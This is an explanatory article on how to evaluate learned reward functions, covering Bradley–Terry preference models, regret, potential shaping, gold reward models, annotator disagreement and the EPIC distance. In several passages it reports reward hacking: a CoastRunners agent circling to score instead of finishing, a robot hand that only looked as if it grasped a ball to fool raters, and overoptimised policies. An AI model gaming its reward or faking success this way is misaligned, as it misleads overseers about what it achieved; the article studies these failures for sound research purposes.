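# Evaluating, comparing and interpreting learned reward functions

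## What a learned reward function is and what it means to judge one

A learned reward function is fitted to human data, assigns a number to behaviour, and serves as a training target. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards those that received more reward. In an arcade game, a programmer can use the game's score as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensors can roughly capture the task, but a robot that maximises the formula will often do something nobody wanted. Instead, researchers can collect demonstrations or judgements from people and fit the reward to those.

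The fitted function can be wrong too, and since it is usually a large neural network, nobody can find the mistake by reading it. Judging a learned reward function means finding out whether a system that maximises it would do what people intended. A reward function that expresses this intent exactly is called a true reward. It is usually unknown, and there may be more than one.

### States, actions and returns

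*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2 degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A policy gives a probability to each action in each state; for example, a policy could turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The physics of the room determines the next state, and the loop repeats. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states, rewards and a discount factor.

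What the policy should maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over time:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. Environments and policies both involve chance, so we judge a policy $\pi$ by its expected return $J(\pi)$. An optimal policy maximizes $J$.

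A chatbot is a simpler case of the same scheme. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode ends there, so there is nothing to discount. The learned reward function is a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. If the only reward arrives with the last token, the return is the same either way.

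### Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

The older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from demonstrations of a task and looks for a reward function under which they would be optimal. But many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal. Algorithms therefore require another rule for choosing among the candidates, or, in the Bayesian version, keep a probability distribution over them. The approach also requires a person who can demonstrate the task, which rules out tasks such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

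Comparisons require less effort from people. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They typically answered in three to five seconds. While the policy acted and learned from the current reward estimate, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward estimate was updated to fit their choices. With 700 comparisons, policies for simulated robots performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons and under an hour of human time, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward.

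To turn choices into scores, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Take a gap of 2 in favour of A. Then $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135, and 1 divided by 1.135 is about 0.88, so the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to each one. At a gap of 2 the penalty is 0.13 if the person did choose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. (For video clips, the score is the sum of the rewards along the clip.)

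Only the gap enters the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to forget. Suppose someone adds a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt. Then

$$[r(x, y_A) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_B) + c(x)] = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$$

and no prediction changes. The comparisons therefore leave those constants completely open. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean that the first response is better than the second, and an average score over many prompts has no natural zero. The scale is a different matter: doubling all the scores turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 4, and a prediction of 88% into one of 98%.

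### How a reward model steers a policy

Engineers use a reward model in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. They sample N responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first.

The other way is to train the policy, which is the final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, sample responses from the current policy, score them, and adjust the policy's parameters so that responses with higher scores become more probable. Then they sample again from the changed policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

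$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for distance from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt affects neither best-of-N nor training, because it preserves the ranking within that prompt and shifts the objective by the same amount for every policy. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't affect best-of-N either, but it does affect training, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

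Both uses favour high scores, which moves the policy away from the data that people labelled. Suppose the reward model overrates an odd kind of response that was too rare in the data for any label to correct the mistake. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so the policy soon produces far more of these responses than the labellers ever saw. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and Pan and colleagues describe the reward model as having to extrapolate rather than interpolate as the policy moves into more distant parts of that space. Lambert notes that training with PPO typically moves much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does.

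Christiano and colleagues saw this effect in the arcade game Pong. When they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons throughout training, as their main method did.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect rewards with increasing pressure in many small artificial environments where they knew the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. This is evidence that the pattern is common, but not an estimate of how often a learned reward will fail, because the figure depends on the mix of environments and the imperfect rewards were random blends of two reward functions, made without human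 data.

### Regret

The natural measure of the damage is regret: how much true reward is lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat{R}$ for the learned one, and $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{\hat{R}}$ for policies that are optimal under each. Then

$$\text{regret} = J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat{R}})$$

Both terms use the true reward. What the second policy earns under the learned reward does not come into it.

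Raw regret depends on the units of the true reward. Multiplying that reward by ten makes regret ten times larger without changing the policy's behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides regret by the range of returns that policies can achieve, $\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)$. If the best policy earns 100, the worst earns 20 and the policy trained on the learned reward earns 80, the regret is 20 and the normalised regret is 20/80, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the trained policy does as well as the best policy, and 1 means it does as badly as the worst.

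Real training rarely reaches an optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues also use a stricter measure that covers training that stops partway. It is the largest loss of true reward that could result from switching from any policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward.

### Potential shaping and equivalent rewards

Two reward functions can assign quite different numbers and still have the same optimal policies. The main example is potential shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and add its discounted change to the reward:

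$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, and if $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, only the first survives. Multiplying $R$ by a positive number $k$ as well gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

$$J'(\pi) = k\,J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The policy doesn't affect the starting state $s_0$, so $J'$ and $J$ rank policies in the same order.

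The thermostat example shows that this is less obvious than the algebra suggests. Let the potential be minus the distance from 70°F, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and start at 65°F. Jumping straight to 70 and staying there earns a shaping reward of 5, all on the first step. Staying at 65 forever earns 0.5 at every step, but the discounted total is 0.5/0.1, which is also 5. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards, yet no policy can raise its return by looping. In tasks that end, the potential of every final state must also be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Under that condition, shaping a one-step chatbot episode subtracts a constant for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry model also leaves undetermined.

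*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) first proved that adding a potential-shaping term to a reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term may make a worse policy optimal, unless it only rescales the reward by a positive factor. So an evaluator should not compare two reward functions number by number, and the distances in later sections remove shaping and scale first.

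Equivalent rewards can still differ in how easy they are to learn from. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, which were generated from the true reward, did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward itself, perhaps because the learned reward was better shaped and gave credit earlier.

### Training a policy and watching it

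The traditional way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and evaluate the policy. If the true reward is known, as in a simulator, the evaluator measures regret. If not, people watch the policy's behaviour and judge it against a description of the goal. This method tests what the evaluator cares about, but it takes a lot of time and computation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that it can also make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good.

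A good reward can look bad because the training algorithm failed to maximise it. The policy that the evaluator observes depends on the reward, the algorithm, its settings and the amount of training, so any of these could cause a poor result. More careful engineering does not always help. Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

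A bad reward can also look good because it happens to work in one environment. Gleave and colleagues trained policies in a simulated maze where a point must get around a wall to a goal, then moved the wall and trained again from scratch. Policies trained on the true reward earned about −6 in both mazes. A reward recovered from demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning gave −6.91 in the original maze, close to expert performance, but −28.5 in the new one. A reward fitted to comparisons gave −6.62 and −7.02. Testing only in the original maze would have shown little difference between the two learned rewards. To take an extreme case, a reward might only give credit for visiting the places an expert visited. A policy trained on it would reproduce the expert's route, which is blocked once the wall has moved.

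An evaluator can often tell the two confusions apart by using the learned reward to score behaviour known to be good, such as an expert's run. If the expert outscores the trained policy, the algorithm failed to find a policy that earns as much reward as the expert, and the poor result is only weak evidence against the reward. If the trained policy outscores the expert while behaving worse, the reward is at fault. This comparison can't detect a reward that works only in the original maze, so the evaluator also has to test the reward in a changed environment.

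### The order of work

Training a policy is the slowest test and the hardest to interpret, so it makes sense to leave it until faster tests have ruled out some candidates. The evaluator first has to choose a stand-in for the true reward, and any faults in it will affect every later result. If the stand-in is itself a reward function, the next step is to compare the two functions directly, using a method that ignores shaping and scale. If it is a set of human choices, the next step is to count how often the reward model matches choices it was not fitted to, preferably on responses from the policy that will be trained.

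The next steps are to check whether the stated probabilities are right and to search deliberately for behaviour that scores too high. The search is worth doing early because optimisation will search for the same behaviour anyway. Looking inside the network can then help explain what the search finds. The remaining candidates are then used in training, with more than one random seed and in at least one environment that differs from the original.

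## Choosing a reference standard when the true reward is unknown

An evaluator needs a reference to score a learned reward function against, but the true reward is almost never available. There are six common substitutes.

| Reference | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward in a simulator | Exact regret, over as many runs as the evaluator wants | Mistakes in the hand-written reward |
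| Checkable answers | Whether high scores go to responses that pass a test | Whatever the test leaves out |
| Gold reward model | What happens under heavy optimisation, at low cost | Biases common to both models |
| Stronger AI judge | Agreement with a more capable model on open-ended tasks | The judge's own biases |
| Human labels | Agreement with the people who gave them | Mistakes that those people share |
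| Human ratings of the finished policy | Whether people like the final behaviour | Whether the reward or the training caused a fault |

### Hand-written rewards and checkable answers

In a simulator, researchers can hide a hand-written reward from the learning algorithm, use it to generate comparisons, and measure how much of it a policy trained on the learned reward earns. This tests whether a method can recover a known function, but it is no evidence that the function expresses what anyone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the racing game CoastRunners, in which a trained system never finished the course because it could score more by crashing around in circles. A learned reward that matched the game's score perfectly would pass the test, and a system trained on it would still crash around in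 circles instead of finishing.

Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, but the checks are imperfect. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. The choice of check can also change how good a reward model looks. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) evaluated a reward model on computer-use tasks. It judged individual steps correctly 86.0% of the time, but its step scores predicted the outcome of the task only 55.2% of the time.

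### Gold reward models and AI judges

Most requests to a chatbot have no checkable answer, and studies of optimisation need far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Researchers therefore usually pick a reward model and treat its scores as the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Because the gold model can score any response, they could see when further optimisation stopped raising the gold score.

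Researchers still use this design. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They left testing with human preferences to future work.

A gold model is itself a learned reward function, with undiscovered faults. A proxy trained on its labels tends to pick up those faults, and the gold model then scores them as successes. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that rambles will score well under both. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models correlate with one another, so their results may not carry over to people. They also note that their design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping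 a ball.

Using a gold model from elsewhere is of limited help because separately released models can share training data. Shang and colleagues kept their gold model, ArmoRM, out of the 13 reward models they used in training, which at least prevents a model from being evaluated against itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two leading reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, whose developers had both trained on parts of the HelpSteer2 dataset. If one served as the gold model for the other, any quirk of HelpSteer2's annotators would count as correct.

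Conclusions about overoptimisation can depend on the choice of gold model, so it is useful to repeat the study with a second one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from one base model and one dataset, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell under strong optimisation. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies.

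Shang and colleagues repeated their experiments, once with another gold model and once with a GPT model as judge, and saw similar trends, so their result is less likely to be an artifact of ArmoRM. All three models could still share a bias, so a few hundred human labels on the optimised responses would probably add more than a fourth model.

A stronger AI judge has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner where human annotators disagreed. The judges also marked systems down for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, though developers may well want both behaviors.

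### Human labels and the ceiling they set

Human labels avoid the circularity, but people often disagree. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind two preference datasets that had been public only in pooled form. MultiPref has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

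To find out why, the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting appeared in 20% and 32%, requests with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. It's hard to call either preference a mistake. The sorting was a matter of judgement (the researchers' own agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6), but the gap between length and errors is large enough that carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation.

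Carelessness is still the best case to start with, because its effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose each label matches the true preference with probability $q = 0.85$, and the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A perfect model then scores 85%. A model that is right with probability $p = 0.90$ agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78$$

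So it scores 78%. A model that guesses still scores 50%. The evaluator can also work backwards from the measured accuracy $A$:

$$p = \frac{A - (1-q)}{2q - 1}$$

We can estimate $q$ from how often two labellers agree. Under the same assumptions they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 74.5% when $q$ is 0.85. Taking the majority of three labels raises the ceiling from 85% to about 94%.

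These assumptions fail on real data. A model may have learned the labellers' mistakes. One that reproduced every label would score 100% while being right 85% of the time, so a score above the estimated ceiling is a reason to look for mistakes the model shares with the labellers. Labellers also make more mistakes on close pairs. In one experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which flips close pairs most often, and 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. A perfect copy of the gold model would therefore match only 66.4% of those labels.

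More labels don't resolve disagreements about taste. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, adding a thousand labellers will leave the split at about 60/40, and the best possible guess about one person's choice will be right 60% of the time. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so accuracy on it measures performance on the easier pairs.

Reward models also tend to obscure these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pooled HelpSteer2 scores and measured the difference between the rewards it gave the two responses in each pair. The average difference was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them called a tie. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, it was 1.34, closer to the average for agreement than to the average for ties.

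### One reward for people who want different things

When a single reward is fitted to people who disagree, it is unclear what that reward represents. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or which instructions they received. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

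For example, suppose the information lowers the value of a response by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Including it adds $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units per user on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor the response without it, so the fitted Bradley–Terry reward gap is $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39. Training on this reward would remove the information, because the comparisons record which response people preferred but not how strongly they preferred it.

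Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can represent any set of scores. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its Borda count is 0.7. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. If C is removed from the dataset, A comes first. A pooled reward thus depends on which other responses are in the data, as well as on what people want.

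Pooling comparisons from different people is harmless if their hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Under mild conditions, the fitted reward then ranks responses by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can recover the average in every case. The average isn't always the right target either, because it can give a few people with extreme preferences a great deal of power.

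Their experiment with a real dataset, HH-RLHF, shows how much the reference matters. Half of its labels mark which response is more helpful, and half mark which is less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the combined model. But on held-out helpfulness labels, the helpfulness model was the most accurate of the three, at 72.6%, and the harmlessness model performed at chance.

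A benchmark can instead make the context explicit. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Ma, Gao and colleagues took criteria specific to each user and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash write one response that met them and one that avoided them. Human raters confirmed the difference, giving the preferred responses an average of at least 4.84 and the rejected ones less than 1.5 on a five-point scale for the personal criteria. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area.

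That figure is hard to interpret because the reward models received no information about the user in the main test, so they must have relied on general cues. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between personal criteria and general preferences, and their raters found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful (4.30 against 4.97 on questions about society and culture). The top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the responses. It may be the most capable model tested, but a version of the test with responses written by another model would help to show whether it benefited from judging its own.

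### Separating values from errors

Suppose there were only one labeller, with settled values. Their choices would still reflect both those values and their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward function $R$, which contains the values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the biases. Observers see only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Even if they knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, very different explanations would fit:

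- The person values $R$ and pursues it with ordinary human biases.
- The person values the exact opposite, $-R$, and gets everything backwards.
- The person values nothing and acts by reflex.
- The person values each action for its own sake, so everything they do is perfectly rational.

All four predict the same behaviour, so watching for longer can't tell them apart. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in rewards inferred from demonstrations, which new environments can partly resolve.

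Preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The reflex explanation needs only the policy and a few extra lines. The realistic one must also specify the size of every bias and explain why, for example, an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish $R$ from $-R$, because reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. The weakest step is the claim that the realistic explanation is much longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture with qualitative support. They prove the rest for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

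In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and believe the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe his confidence is a sign that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites.

Replies to the argument add either assumptions or data. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that people choose the better option more often than not and that their errors are random. This rules out $-R$, but the fitted reward then includes every systematic error as if it were something people value. If labellers reliably fall for a confident tone, the reward will favour one. Some researchers instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences.

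For data, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining how Alice makes her decision. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested. That condition is much harder to meet for a human brain. Asking Alice is easier, but people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

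Human labels are still useful. People routinely judge one another's values and mistakes, and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But the argument does rule out getting those assumptions from behaviour. An evaluator who lets labellers check the facts, and trusts their second answer over their first, has assumed that the first was a mistake. That assumption is sensible, but the evaluator should state it in the write-up.

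### Choosing and reporting a reference

The reference standard should depend on the claim being tested. A hand-written reward or two unrelated gold models may be enough to test a claim about a training method, such as whether more data delays overoptimisation. Testing whether a reward model captures what users want requires labels from those users, several per pair, on responses like the ones the policy will produce. When answers can be checked, it makes sense to use that check as the reference and read a sample of passes and failures by hand. Human ratings of the finished policy should come last, because they require a full training run and raters can be fooled by appearances, as with the robot hand.

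A report that uses human labels as the reference should state who the labellers were, what instructions they had, how many judged each pair, how often they agreed, and how many pairs the evaluator removed for disagreement. It should also give accuracy on disputed pairs separately. If the reference is a gold model or an AI judge, the report should name it, describe any training data it shares with the models under test, and give the result with a second reference. The estimated ceiling should appear next to the accuracy, because 78% is a strong result if the labels are right 85% of the time but a much weaker one if they are right 98% of the time.

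## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Sometimes the reference standard is a reward function, such as a hand-written reward in a simulator. An evaluator can then compare it with the learned reward directly, without training a policy. The distance between the two rewards should be zero when they always lead to the same choices, and small when optimising one does little harm as measured by the other.

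### Why plain numerical distance fails

The L2 distance between two reward functions is the square root of the summed squared differences between their rewards on every transition. Skalse and colleagues point out that it can overstate or understate how differently the two functions rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes no decision but produces a function far from the original. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two functions that have nearly identical values but rank policies in opposite order.

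Correlation ignores scale, so it solves that problem. It doesn't solve potential shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the optimal policies. Take a world with two states, A and B, where a policy can move from either state to the other or stay put. The discount factor is 0.9. Moving from A to B pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Now shape this reward with a potential of 10 at A and 0 at B:

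| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −1 | −0.275 |
| A to B | 1 | −9 | 0.275 |
| B to A | 0 | 9 | 0.225 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |

The only move that originally earned anything now has the lowest reward of the four. The best policy under both the original and shaped rewards is still to shuttle between A and B. This is true even though the two rewards correlate at about −0.79 when the four moves are weighted equally, which would normally suggest that they are close to opposites. The last column shows what remains after removing the shaping, and it is the same for both.

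### EPIC

That column comes from Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced. It has two steps. The first is canonicalisation, which converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',U,S') - R(s,U,S') - \gamma R(S,U,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states from a chosen distribution, and $U$ is a random action. The potential of $s$ lowers the reward for this move out of $s$ and the average reward for moves out of $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels it. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way against the average for moves out of $s'$, and the last term removes any constant.

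In the original two-state reward, moves out of A pay 0.5 on average, moves out of B pay 0, and the overall average is 0.25. After shaping, these averages are −5, 4.5 and −0.25. The canonical reward for moving from A to B, before and after shaping, is

$$1 + 0.9(0) - 0.5 - 0.9(0.25) = 0.275$$

$$-9 + 0.9(4.5) - (-5) - 0.9(-0.25) = 0.275$$

The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance:

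$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for perfect anticorrelation. For the two-state pair it is 0, but it would have been 0.95 without canonicalisation.

Two examples illustrate the scale. A reward that gives 1 for moving from B to A is at a distance of 0.10 from the original reward, and its best policy is still to shuttle. One that gives 1 for staying at A is at a distance of 0.88, and its best policy is to stay there.

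In a large environment nobody can enumerate every transition, so the evaluator samples:

1. Collect a batch of transitions from a coverage distribution, for example by running a policy that acts at random.
2. Draw a second batch of states and actions.
3. For each transition in the first batch, compute the canonical reward under both functions, using averages over the second batch in place of the expectations.
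4. Correlate the two lists and convert the result to a distance.

EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it obeys the triangle inequality but can assign zero distance to two different reward functions. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate. An evaluator can build a faster stand-in once, establish that it lies within, for example, 0.02 of the true reward, and compare every learned reward with the stand-in. Each learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most 0.02 more than its distance from the stand-in.

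Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret:

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

$K$ is large when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make often. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, even in environments the evaluator has never seen, provided the coverage includes the transitions that matter there.

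Numerically, though, the bound is very loose. In the two-state world, starting from A, $K$ is 4, the norm of the reward is 1 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10. A distance of 0.10 therefore guarantees only that the regret is at most 64, but the best policy earns just 5.26. The distance would have to be below about 0.008 for the bound to rule anything out, so the practical case for EPIC depends on experiments.

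### The maze experiment

Gleave and colleagues built two simpler distances to compare with EPIC. Episode return correlation (ERC) measures how closely episode returns under the two rewards correlate. It fails when episodes start in different states, because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, and a large enough potential outweighs the rest of the return. Adding the same large potential to two unrelated rewards therefore makes their returns correlate, while adding opposite potentials to two equivalent rewards makes their returns correlate negatively. The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches all the rescaled and reshaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other reward. That search is slow and may not find the minimum distance.

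In a task where a point moves along a line towards a target, EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001, while ERC gave one such pair a distance of 0.56 and NPEC gave the same pair 0.58. Computing all the NPEC distances took 31 hours. EPIC and ERC took under two hours, and a rougher EPIC estimate took 17 seconds.

The harder test was PointMaze, the simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall that later moves. The researchers learned four rewards from synthetic data generated with the true reward. They measured each one's EPIC distance from the true reward in the original maze, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both. Then they trained new policies on each reward in both mazes, with nine random seeds.

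| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
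| Adversarial inverse RL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" (hand-written trap) | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, policies trained on the two learned rewards close to the true one did well, and policies trained on the two distant ones did badly. The separation is clear, but it comes from only four learned rewards in one task, and the distances don't predict the small differences between the policies that did well.

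In an earlier version of the paper, the adversarially learned reward failed only after the wall moved. In the final version, new policies trained on these rewards fail in both mazes. The policies that the adversarial algorithm trains alongside the rewards do well, earning −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Someone who looked only at these policies would have concluded that the algorithm had recovered a good reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions these policies make, but wrong on those a new policy tries while learning. The EPIC distances revealed the fault without any new training.

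The "Mirage" row shows how EPIC can mislead. This reward matches the true one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy seldom reaches that spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. With either as the source of transitions, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than every learned reward in the table, yet a policy trained on it gets a return of about −30. Only the mixture gets around the wall and strays from the goal often enough to reach the spot.

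Gleave and colleagues therefore advise covering a broad range of plausible transitions. EPIC was fairly stable except on Mirage. The distances of the learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two across the three sources of transitions, and their ranking stayed the same. NPEC was much less stable. Under NPEC, the states-only adversarial reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based reward was on random transitions, but only twice as far on expert ones.

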